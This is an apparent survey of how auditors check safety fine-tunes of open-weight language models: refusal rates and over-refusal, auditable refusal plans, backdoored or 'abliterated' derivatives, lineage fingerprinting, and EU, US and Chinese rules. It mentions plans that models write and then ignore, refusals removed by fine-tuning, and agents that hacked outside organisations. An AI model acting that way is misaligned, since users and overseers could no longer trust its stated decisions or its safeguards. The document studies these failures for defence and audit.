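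The visible decision was often wrong. Without intervention, the model refused about two thirds of the safe prompts, including a question about how to kill a Python process. An auditor could see immediately that the classifier had caused the error. This is an advantage over an ordinary model, but the auditor couldn't tell from the bit why the classifier had flagged the prompt. The change also reduced the model's score on school mathematics from 36.1% to 24.0%. Few developers would accept these drawbacks, though the researchers expect more varied training data to reduce them.

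*AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026) has the model write out its decision as a short plan in a fixed format before it responds. The plan labels the request as benign, a jailbreak or an attempt to extract secrets such as a hidden system prompt. It also commits the model to answering, refusing or deflecting, and lists any constraints on the answer. The operator can log the plan and show the user only the answer.

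A model could learn to write sensible plans and then ignore them, or to refuse everything regardless of the plan. To discourage both, the researchers train it with a reward called FaithGate:

| Plan | Answer | Basic reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Safe | +2 |
| Wrong | Safe | −0.5 |
| Correct | Unsafe | −2 |
| Malformed | Any | 0 |

"Safe" here also includes answering a harmless request helpfully. The reward also includes smaller terms for safety, usefulness and format. A model that labels a jailbreak benign and then refuses it therefore loses points, even though the refusal was right.

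The researchers compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct:

| Training | ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original instruct model | 63.0% | 1.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on answers, without plans | 20.5% | 15.6% |
| Plans, with rewards for plan and answer added together | 24.0% | 11.0% |
| Plans with FaithGate | 11.6% | 2.0% |

Linking the reward for the answer to the plan, instead of adding the rewards, cut the attack success rate from 24.0% to 11.6% and over-refusal from 11.0% to 2.0%. The original model refused even fewer harmless requests but complied with most of the harmful ones.

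The plans are less dependable than the answers. With FaithGate, the model labelled the threat correctly in 72% of cases, and its answer matched the planned action in 80%. Some of the mismatches may have occurred because only 83% of the plans were in a valid format. Even so, an auditor who read only the plans would misjudge some of what the model did. Comparing each plan with its answer takes little effort, and an operator can replace any answer that doesn't match its plan with a standard refusal.

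A plan that matches the answer may still not have caused it. The prompt alone could lead the model to refuse, and the model could then write a plan that fits. Jampani and colleagues don't claim to have ruled this out. An auditor could test this by editing the plan before the model writes its answer, as Feng and colleagues set the safety bit by hand. If the model still refuses after the auditor changes "refuse" to "answer", the plan at best describes the decision.

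### From where it changed to what it will do

Some internal evidence supports predictions. If removing a circuit stops refusals and removing random neurons doesn't, damage to that circuit will probably weaken refusals. But the location of a change is a poor predictor of its effects on new prompts, as Yu and colleagues' safety training shows.

One study trained Llama-3-8B to refuse while allowing only the neurons in its refusal circuit to change. By subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, an auditor could confirm that more than 99% of the MLP neurons and all the attention layers had stayed the same. The attack success rate fell from 50.3% to 5.7% on HarmBench, but only from 64.5% to 62.0% on the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The auditor could not have predicted this difference from the list of changed neurons.

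An auditor also can't safely ignore the parts of a model that seem not to hold refusals. Zong and colleagues found that attention layers carried few refusals from one model to another. But in most of Bao and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning changed only attention weights, and models trained to comply with harmful requests still tended to become easier to attack. By default, TRACE reads only those weights, so it would find no update to score if someone trained an adapter for the MLP layers alone.

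TRACE's scores followed the share of harmful training almost perfectly, but they followed the measured attack success rate (ASR) less closely, with rank correlations from 0.72 for Mistral to 0.93 for Llama. For Mistral, a linear fit on the scores explained just under half of the variation in ASR.

Internal methods are more useful for deciding what to test. An auditor responsible for 72 derivatives could score all of them from their weights before generating any responses, then test the highest-scoring ones first. If model diffing turned up a feature related to copyright or financial advice, the auditor could write prompts on that subject, which a general safety benchmark might not cover. Low-scoring derivatives would still need at least the short behavioural test, because they could include the backdoored models and the ones that lost their refusals by accident.

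## Can a safety fine-tune be reproduced, and a model's origin checked?

An auditor can repeat a safety fine-tune as well as read its effects from the weights. If the auditor starts from the same weights, follows the developer's recipe and gets a model that refuses the same requests, the recipe is probably complete and accurate. But the auditor has to know exactly which weights the developer started from, and most model pages on Hugging Face don't list a parent model.

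### What another team needs

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact starting checkpoint | The owner of a repository can replace its files without changing its name |
| The training data in its final form | The team may include examples that the developer filtered out |
| The code and library versions | A newer library may process the same data differently |
| The settings, such as learning rate and number of epochs | The model may learn too little or lose other skills |
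| The random seeds | The results vary more than they need to |
| The chat template, which marks where each turn of a conversation begins and ends | The model gets a format it never trained on and may refuse less often |
| The judge model and its instructions | Another judge may score the same answers differently |
| The test prompts | Nobody can compare the two teams' attack success rates (ASRs) |

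The same model name can refer to different checkpoints, because the owner can change the default revision at any time. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of post-training, used the default revision of each model. It therefore lists each checkpoint's snapshot hash, which identifies one state of a repository.

Leaving one setting out of a report can reverse the result when another team tries to reproduce it. Seth and colleagues repaired their fine-tuned medical model by adding a safety weight difference. At a strength of 0.2, the repair raised the refusal rate on HarmBench from 57.5% to 72.0%, and the score on a medical exam stayed at about 50%. In a separate run at full strength, the refusal rate fell to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%. A team that knew the method but not the strength could have concluded that the repair was harmful.

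The team also needs a judge that it can run itself. A company can change or withdraw a judge that runs only on its own servers, and nobody could then repeat the original scoring.

### What developers publish

Most open-weight developers publish the final weights and a description. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) wrote in November 2026 that researchers often have no access to the intermediate checkpoints, training data or code. This lack of access limits even studies that don't try to repeat the training. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined six base models and their post-trained versions. For OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, the researchers could follow a change from one stage of post-training to the next. For the other three, which included Gemma and Qwen models, they could only compare the base model with the final version.

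A few projects publish nearly everything. Ettinger and colleagues released the data, code and checkpoints for Olmo 3, along with their test code and training logs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release for a model with 16 billion parameters, including checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss model with one repository for each stage of post-training and a public list of dataset versions and licences. Users have to accept a usage policy to download the final models, and the developers can then send them updates. The developers can therefore tell users about a safety problem, which most open-weight developers have no way to do, although this doesn't remove faulty copies.

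A team can repeat a safety fine-tune without the pretraining data, because fine-tuning starts from the finished base model. Tülu 3 is built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and *Project Greenhouse* (2026) notes that it comes with the data, code and recipes for its post-training. *Project Greenhouse* uses a stricter standard and excludes a later Tülu model because the pretraining data and recipes for its base model aren't fully available. An auditor needs those to find out whether a refusal came from post-training or from earlier training data.

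Ai2's two newest releases are less useful for studying refusals. According to *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, the five Olmicro models come with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, but all five are base models. A team could use them to test its own safety recipe cheaply from several starting points.

Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published a day later, describes a 4B research agent released with its weights, training software and simulated search environments. Ai2 trained the agent on stored web pages instead of the live web, mainly to save money. This also helps with reproduction, because live pages change and nobody could repeat the same searches later. For a general recipe that teaches refusals, a team would still use Olmo 3 or Tülu 3.

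Reproducing a fine-tune may be expensive even with a full release. Ettinger and colleagues spent about nine days on post-training for the 32B Olmo 3 Think model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs. They estimated that the whole 56-day project cost $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. At that rate, post-training cost about $440,000. They ran each stage several times to find good settings, so a team that already has those settings should need less. The team also has to choose the right release. Ai2 announced Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025 and Olmo 3.1, whose Think model had more reinforcement learning, 22 days later.

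### Identical weights or the same behaviour?

A second team will rarely get exactly the same weights, even if it follows every instruction. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

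A GPU splits long sums among many small processors, and the order of the additions depends on the chip, the number of GPUs and the software. A different order can change how the result is rounded. Each training step starts from the results of the previous one, so these tiny differences can grow. Instella-MoE was trained on AMD GPUs, so a team that repeated the training on NVIDIA GPUs would almost certainly get different weights.

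Reusing the original seed preserves the order of the training examples and an adapter's starting values, but it doesn't remove rounding differences. A different seed can noticeably change the model's behaviour, as it did in Fraser and colleagues' five runs, which differed only in their seed.

A realistic goal is therefore a model that behaves the same within a margin that both teams accept in advance. The developer can help by training with several seeds and publishing the spread. If three runs have attack success rates (ASRs) of 4%, 5% and 6%, a repeat with 5.5% is a success, while one with 12% suggests that the recipe is incomplete. The test also adds noise. If two models both have a true ASR of 5% and each answers a separate random sample of 500 prompts, their measured rates can differ by 2.7 points by chance. Using the same prompts for both models reduces this noise and shows whether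 they fail on the same requests.

Seth and colleagues give a good example of how to record a fine-tune. For the controlled experiments in SafeTune, they list the adapter's rank, the layers it changes, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs. They also give version numbers for the main software libraries and use seed 42 throughout. They chose a slower attention method because its results are more repeatable, and had the models always pick the most likely next token during tests. They label each fine-tuned checkpoint with its measured drop in refusals, so anyone trying to repair it knows how damaged it was at the start.

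A user can store all the settings for a SafeTune run in one file, but settings typed on the command line override it, so a team should save the settings the program actually used. SafeTune's main limitation is that its published results come from a single seed, so a second team can't tell how large a difference from them would suggest a mistake. Seth and colleagues recognise this and don't rank methods whose scores are close.

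### Finding a model's parent from its weights

If a publisher hasn't named a model's parent, an auditor can try to identify it. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) describe Hugging Face's record of who fine-tuned what as "almost entirely on the honor system". Publishers can leave the parent field blank, and nobody verifies what they enter. Horwitz and colleagues had earlier found that more than 60% of models had no documented parent.

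Disputes over a model's origin have been hard to settle. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE closely resembled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The two models had a correlation of 0.927 on one measure, while unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's. The group's analysis then went offline, and no neutral party was able to rerun it.

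modelDNA is a free tool for making such comparisons. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually moves a model's weights only slightly, whereas two models trained from scratch have unrelated weights. The tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7B model instead of the full 15 gigabytes, which takes about two minutes, and compares four things with a database of 37 foundation models:

- how widely the weights in each layer vary
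- the small sets of numbers that rescale activations between layers
- about half a million weights from each kind of matrix, always taken from the same positions
- the strengths of each matrix's main directions, which stay the same if someone reorders or rotates the weights to hide a copy.

The sampled weights alone are often enough to identify a model's origin. Those of a compressed copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original's and 0.003 with those of an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines all four comparisons into a probability and reports a match only if it is at least 0.90.

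Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 models whose makers had documented the parent. It picked the right parent from eight candidates every time and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94 and the highest for an unrelated model was 0.66.

These results are encouraging, but the test was small. Even with no errors in 107 comparisons, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%. Since each scan compares a model with up to 37 others, a 3% error rate would produce roughly one false match per scan. The tool also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose maker had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

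A safety auditor often needs to know whether a derivative came from a base model or from the instruct model trained from it. The benchmark doesn't test this, because Bin Adil and Aamir left close relatives out of the 107 comparisons. The tool reports a tie when two relatives score within 0.03 of each other. Han and Takahashi used a simpler measurement, the distance between matching weight matrices, and it separated the Russian Llama derivative from those that probably descend from the base model.

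modelDNA can also estimate what went into a merge, a model that someone makes by combining the weights of several others. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average, so the sampled weights y of the merge should be approximately

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, with α₁ + α₂ + … = 1,

where x₁ and x₂ are samples from the possible parents and the α values are their shares. The maker of Monarch-7B had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for its three parents, and the tool estimated 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29. An auditor could use this to find out whether a merge contains a model without refusals. The auditor has to supply the list of possible parents, however, and the estimates can be misleading if a real parent is missing from it.

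### Finding the order of fine-tunes from likelihoods

If a model is available only through an online service, an auditor can't compare its weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a method called TRACE-Edge that needs only the probabilities a model gives to chosen pieces of text. TRACE-Edge is unrelated to the TRACE method for detecting harmful training.

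Fine-tuning a model on a text makes the model more likely to produce that text, and any later fine-tune inherits part of the increase. For two models f and m, the method calculates δ, the average change in log-likelihood from f to m, for each task that someone may have used for training. If f is the parent of m, only one task should show a large increase. The score is

s = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|),

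where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest changes and δ_min is the lowest. For example, suppose someone fine-tunes a root model on mathematics to make model A, then fine-tunes A on translation to make model B.

| Possible step | Change for mathematics | Change for translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root → A | +0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| A → B | 0.0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Root → B | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0.3 |
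| B → A | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The method chooses the family tree with the highest total score. Here that is root → A → B, which scores 1.3. A tree with both A and B descending directly from the root would score 1.1.

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 such trees from Llama and Qwen models. With 100 actual training examples per task, TRACE-Edge identified the right parent for 74% of the models. With similar examples that the models had not trained on, which is usually all an outsider will have, it identified the right parent for 56%, compared with 51% for a method based on how similar the models' outputs were.

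The method also assumes that the auditor knows every task and has every model in the tree, and that none of the models are merges. When the weights are available, they are better evidence. In the same experiments, comparing weights found every parent-child link, although it didn't show which model in each pair came first.

### Checking a claimed parent

An auditor may instead have a specific claim to check. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, test one by building a third model from the supposed parent and child:

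third model = initial weights + parent − child.

In one of the Llama families, the initial weights are Llama-3.1-8B, the parent is a fine-tune called TwinLlama-3.1-8B, and the child is a later fine-tune of that. The child should have kept some of the parent's knowledge, and the third model should reflect what the child lost or changed. The method asks all three models 300 questions, five times each, and converts the answers into vectors. A small trained network then combines the vectors for the child and the third model. If the result is close to the parent's vector, the method accepts the claim.

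The new method identified 97% of true descendants in the Llama family and 99% in a Qwen family, and wrongly accepted 2% and 1% of unrelated models, respectively. An older method identified about 80% of descendants and wrongly accepted 33% and 21% of unrelated models. The new method could also usually distinguish a direct parent from a more distant ancestor, with an AUROC of 0.977 for Llama. This could help an auditor decide whether a derivative came from an instruct model or from that model's base model.

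The method is easier to defeat if someone prunes the child, removing many of its weights. Distilling the child into a student model also makes detection harder. The researchers tested this only on image classifiers, where the detection rate fell from 99% to 76% for the most accurate student. They call this "almost perfect detection", but it misses about a quarter of cases. modelDNA can't detect distillation at all, because the student inherits no weights.

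### Signatures, bills of materials and proofs of training

Auditors could trace a model's origin more easily if publishers released evidence of it with the model. The simplest form of evidence is a digital signature. The publisher hashes each file and signs the hashes with a private key. Anyone can then check the files against the signature using the matching public key, and the check fails if even one weight has changed.

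Signing a model takes little computing time, because the computer only has to read the files once. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025, and NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its own catalogue. But a signature shows who published a file, not that the file is safe. The maker of the "abliterated" Llama model could give it a valid signature. Compressing or fine-tuning a signed model also creates new files, which the original signature doesn't cover.

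An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, including its parent model, datasets, software and licences. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for listing software components, have fields for models and datasets. If a developer found a fault in one safety dataset, a company could search its bills of materials for every model that used that dataset.

Writing the list is easy when the publisher knows the model's history, but much harder for a derivative of a derivative, whose maker may have to reconstruct several other people's work. Since most models on Hugging Face don't have a documented parent, complete bills must be rare there. A bill also shows only what the publisher declared, and a publisher can leave out a dataset by mistake or on purpose.

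A proof of training is stronger, because it links the weights to particular data and a particular procedure. In one version, the trainer saves checkpoints and fixes the order of the data in advance. A verifier then reruns a few randomly chosen segments and compares the results. Suppose a fine-tune has 20 segments and the verifier reruns three. If the trainer secretly added harmful examples to one segment, the verifier has only a 15% chance of choosing it. To raise this to 95%, the verifier would have to rerun 19 segments, which takes almost as much compute as the original training. The verifier also has to tolerate small rounding differences, which leaves some room for cheating.

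The saved checkpoints are much smaller if the fine-tune is a LoRA adapter. A full checkpoint of an 8B model takes about 16 gigabytes, while a rank-16 adapter for its attention layers takes about 27 megabytes. The verifier also needs the optimizer's stored values, which make both a few times larger.

Cryptographers have also developed proofs of training that a verifier can check without rerunning the training or seeing the data. Checking a proof takes less than a second, but producing one is slow. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported about 15 minutes per training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that speed, one pass through 8,000 examples in batches of 16 would take 500 steps, or about 125 hours. Llama-3.2-3B has around 320 times as many parameters as that classifier. On those figures, proving a small safety fine-tune would take far longer than running it.

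| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hashes | Two files are identical | Who made them |
| Signature | The holder of a key signed these exact files | Whether the model is safe, and whether someone stole the key |
| Bill of materials | What the publisher says went into the model | Whether the list is true and complete |
| Weight fingerprint | The weights are consistent with descent from a particular model | What the fine-tune taught, and sometimes which close relative was the parent |
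| Proof of training | This data and procedure produced these weights | Whether the data and procedure made the model safe |

### A record for one safety update

A developer can put most of this information in a short record. The invented example below describes an update to an 8B model that refused harmful requests in English but often complied with the same requests in translation. Legal documentation requirements may include some of the same fields, but this record is meant to let an outsider repeat the work.

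| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Update | Example-8B-Instruct 3.0.1, 1 December 2026 |
| Reason | Version 3.0 complied with 13.0% of translated harmful requests |
| Parent | Example-8B-Instruct 3.0, with its snapshot hash |
| Form of the change | Rank-16 LoRA adapter on the attention layers, with the file's hash |
| Data | 3,000 harmful requests with refusals and 3,000 harmless ones with answers, in 20 languages; dataset version and hash; name of the model that wrote the responses |
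| Code and hardware | Code revision, library versions, one H100 GPU |
| Settings | One epoch, batches of 16, learning rate 0.00002, seeds 1, 2 and 3; released model uses seed 2 |
| Chat template | The file's hash and the system prompt used in training and testing |
| Tests | 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless translated prompts, none of them in the training data; judge model's hash and instructions; likeliest token chosen at each step |
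| ASR | 13.0% before, 4.4% after; 4.1% to 4.9% across the three seeds |
| Over-refusal | 3.0% before, 3.6% after |
| Other skills | Mathematics, coding and general knowledge scores before and after |
| Safety regressions | 21 harmful prompts that version 3.0 refused and 3.0.1 answers |
| Tested on | Version 3.0 only; no derivatives, images or new jailbreak searches |
| How to undo it | Unload the adapter |
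| Signature | The developer's signature on the adapter and on this record |

The ASR fell from 13% (260 failures in 2,000 prompts) to 4.4% (88 failures), but 21 of those 88 failures are new, which a user who saw only the percentages would miss. The "tested on" field matters most to people who have fine-tuned version 3.0, because the adapter may load on their models without fixing the fault.

The developer may not want to publish all the harmful prompts. Seth and colleagues, for example, release no harmful training data and refer users to the original sources of their test prompts. The developer can publish a hash of the private prompts and give the files to auditors on request. The auditors can confirm they have the same prompts the developer used, but everyone else must rely on the auditors' findings.

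## Who is responsible for upkeep, and what must they record?

Even if a developer fully documents a safety update, people who run derivatives of the older version may never see the record. An open-weight model usually passes through several parties before it reaches users, and each party can see and repair only part of it. Current law places duties mainly on large developers and hardly any on people who make small fine-tunes.

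### What each party can know and fix

Suppose a developer publishes an 8B instruct model. A small company fine-tunes it on medical consultations and uploads the result to Hugging Face, and a clinic uses that derivative in a chatbot for patients. A few weeks later, the clinic finds that the chatbot gives dangerous advice about eating disorders.

| Party | What it usually knows | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|
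| Original developer | How it trained and tested the parent model | The official weights, the next version and any service it runs itself |
| Fine-tuner | The fine-tuning data and settings | The derivative, by retraining, patching or withdrawing it |
| Hosting platform | The files, the download counts and whatever publishers declare | The model's page, by adding a warning or removing the files |
| Deployer | Users' questions and the model's failures | Its own service, by adding a guard or changing the model |

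The clinic can act fastest, by putting a guard in front of the chatbot the same day, but it can't tell from a few bad answers whether the fault came from the parent model or from the fine-tuning. The small company could have found out before publishing by running the same prompts on the parent and the fine-tuned model, and only it knows what the fine-tuning data contained.

The original developer may not know that a derivative of its model exists. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can centrally monitor open-weight models, and that these models are often modified in many stages across several countries. A single person in that chain can introduce harmful behaviour, and it is then hard to tell who is accountable.

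The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received. Z.ai can add safeguards to the service it hosts, but people who run the weights on their own hardware don't get them. OpenAI warns businesses that use gpt-oss that they will sometimes need extra safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. A bank with a security team can add these, but a clinic with no engineers may not realise that it is responsible for them.

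### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act places most duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

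Hosting a model doesn't make a platform its provider. If Meta uploads a model to Hugging Face, Meta remains responsible for it, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains. But if a developer expressly excludes use in the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, the second company becomes the provider.

The provider must keep the documentation current throughout the model's lifecycle, which starts with pretraining and continues after release. Later training by the same provider is part of that lifecycle and never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines. A developer who retrains its model to refuse more translated requests therefore updates the existing documents. A version pretrained from scratch presumably needs its own documents,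 because it has its own pretraining run.

The Commission expects a "downstream modifier", such as someone who fine-tunes another provider's model, to become a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The new provider has to document only the changes and the new training data. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the new provider takes on all the duties that apply to such models. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models.

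A fine-tuner often cannot know how much compute training the original model took. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the guidelines contain fallback thresholds for this case of one third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and one third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

The one-third rule is only indicative. Slaughter and May describes the underlying test as whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) adds that compute is not the only possible trigger. Someone who removes the refusals from a systemic-risk model might therefore become a provider after very little training. The Commission's FAQ gives this reading little support, because it mentions only the compute threshold and calls such cases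 exceptional. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

### How far below the threshold most fine-tunes are

Researchers usually estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training run. When a model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter.

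For an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/150,000 as many.

| | Operations | Tokens needed with this model |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 7.2 × 10²³ | 15 trillion |
| One third of the original training | 2.4 × 10²³ | 5 trillion |
| Fallback threshold | 3.3 × 10²² | About 690 billion |
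| Example fine-tune | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 100 million |

The fine-tuner would have to repeat this training 50,000 times to reach one third of the original training compute. Training a LoRA adapter takes about a third less compute than the formula gives, because the program doesn't calculate adjustments for the frozen weights.

Computing power used to write synthetic training data also counts towards the total. If a 70B model wrote all 100 million tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, it would use 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly three times as many as the fine-tuning itself. Even then, the total would be about 1/38,000 of the original compute. Computing power used for evaluation doesn't count, so nobody has to cut safety tests to stay below the threshold.

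Much smaller fine-tunes can weaken refusals. In the SafeTune experiments, training Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 medical consultations was enough. If the consultations averaged 1,000 tokens, which is probably an overestimate, this training took about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than 1/200,000 of the fallback threshold. Editing the weights to suppress a refusal direction takes almost no training compute.

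The compute rule is better suited to new capabilities, which usually take a lot of training to add. A company that continues pretraining on five trillion tokens may well have made a substantially different model, and the rule would catch it. Weakening refusals can take much less training, so a compute threshold low enough to catch every fine-tune that might do so would include practically all fine-tunes.

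Orrick notes that the guidelines leave open whether successive changes by the same modifier count together toward the limit. This hardly matters for ordinary fine-tunes, since it would take 50,000 of them to reach it. It could matter for a company that repeatedly continues pretraining someone else's model and stays just under the limit each time.

### What the open-source exemption leaves in place

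Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from several of these duties. They don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, but the clinic couldn't learn from either whether its chatbot refuses dangerous requests.

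The exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models, but many popular open-weight models used too little training compute to be automatically presumed systemic-risk. The 8B model in the example used about a fourteenth of the 10²⁵-operation threshold. A 70B model trained on the same data would use 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is also below the threshold. Unless the Commission designates such a model as systemic-risk, the EU's rules for general-purpose models don't require its open-source developer, or someone who fine-tunes it lightly, to measure refusals after an update.

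A model with published weights qualifies only if its licence allows anyone to use, change and redistribute it, without limits such as a ban on commercial use or a maximum number of users. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so Llama 3 probably doesn't qualify. A licence can still restrict high-risk uses if the restrictions are reasonable and don't discriminate between users.

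A developer can also lose the exemption by charging money, which affects how it might fund upkeep. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu lists paid access to maintenance, updates or essential security features among the signs that a developer is monetising a model. A developer who sells safety patches by subscription could therefore lose the exemption and have to document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it. This protects users from paying for repairs, but it also rules out an obvious way to fund them. Developers can still sell optional premium support if the model and its core functions remain free.

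A separate part of the AI Act regulates systems by their purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, explains that someone whose modification produces a high-risk AI system may become its new provider. Deciding whether people can have credit is a high-risk use, so a bank that turned a small Llama derivative into a credit-risk assistant could have extensive duties, however little compute it used. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that EU legislators have postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027.

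The table summarises what the rules mean for different kinds of change.

| Change | Who has duties | What they must record |
|---|---|---|
| The original provider trains the model further | The original provider | Updated documentation for the same model, unless exempt |
| Someone else fine-tunes it with less than one third of the compute | Normally only the original provider | Nothing new from the fine-tuner |
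| Someone else uses more than one third | Both | The changes and new data, from the modifier |
| The same, for a systemic-risk model | Both | The modifier's own risk assessments, tests and incident reports as well |
| Someone turns the model into a high-risk system | The provider of the new system | Documents for the whole system, once those rules apply |

### Updated reports and "similarly safe" models

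Providers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter asks signatories to keep current documentation for every model and retain their records for ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. An auditor could use these records to see what a developer claimed about an older version that people still run.

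The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) goes further but covers only models with systemic risk. Signatories commit to evaluating these models throughout their lifecycle and checking that safeguards still work. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must go through the risk process before releasing a new model and again before any significant update.

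Signatories can skip some of this work if a model is "similarly safe" to one that has already met the Code's requirements. They don't need independent outside evaluators for such a model, and they may not have to publish summaries of their safety reports. The comparison depends on benchmark results and on features such as the models' architecture, according to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This information is typically available only for models from the same provider, though some other models may be exceptions. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a speaker at an event run by the research organisation FAR.AI called the clause "pretty broad ranging".

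The clause makes sense for a minor update or a smaller model in the same family, since repeating every outside test would add little. But it assumes that similar models have similar risks, which is less certain for refusals than for dangerous knowledge. Chang and colleagues found noticeably different weaknesses in models that differed only in their pretraining seed, and Gemma 3 appeared easier to attack than Gemma 2. A developer who uses the exemption should at least run a new attack search on both versions.

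### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now inspect models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give models that were already on the market until 2 August 2027 to comply. This deadline applies to Llama 3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3. Their developers won't have to retrain them if that is technically or economically infeasible, provided they explain why in the documentation.

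The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. These companies can now complain if a provider's documentation is inadequate. This won't help the clinic much if the open-source exemption means the provider doesn't have to give it any documentation.

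The first major test of these powers concerns AI agents, not derivative models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies for more details in November.

Uuk also describes an open letter that criticises the EU for relying on providers' own declarations in the most demanding parts of the rules. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. For an open-weight model, evaluation results are easier to check than compute, because anyone can rerun the tests if the developer publishes the prompts and the judge. The one-third rule depends on the amount of training compute, which an outsider can't determine from the finished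 weights.

### California, Washington and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, counting any fine-tuning they add later. That threshold is about 139 times the compute of the 8B model in the example. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so a developer who regards a safety fine-tune as minor might not report it. Someone who lightly fine-tunes a covered model doesn't take on these duties, because their own compute is below the threshold.

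The US government's voluntary safety review for AI models apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues for including them because American companies widely use capable Chinese models that would otherwise escape review. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* instead proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights, partly because Chinese developers have become the default choice. Making such a safe harbour conditional on tests and records would give developers a reason to maintain both.

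China's main rules for generative AI, adopted in 2023, apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. A company that fine-tunes Qwen for a public chatbot is responsible for what the chatbot produces, even if Alibaba trained the original model. It must also use foundation models from lawful sources. Someone who only publishes a derivative model's weights appears to fall outside these duties. The company offering the service can correct it quickly, but may know little about how earlier fine-tuners changed the model.

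### How many open-weight developers run suitable tests?

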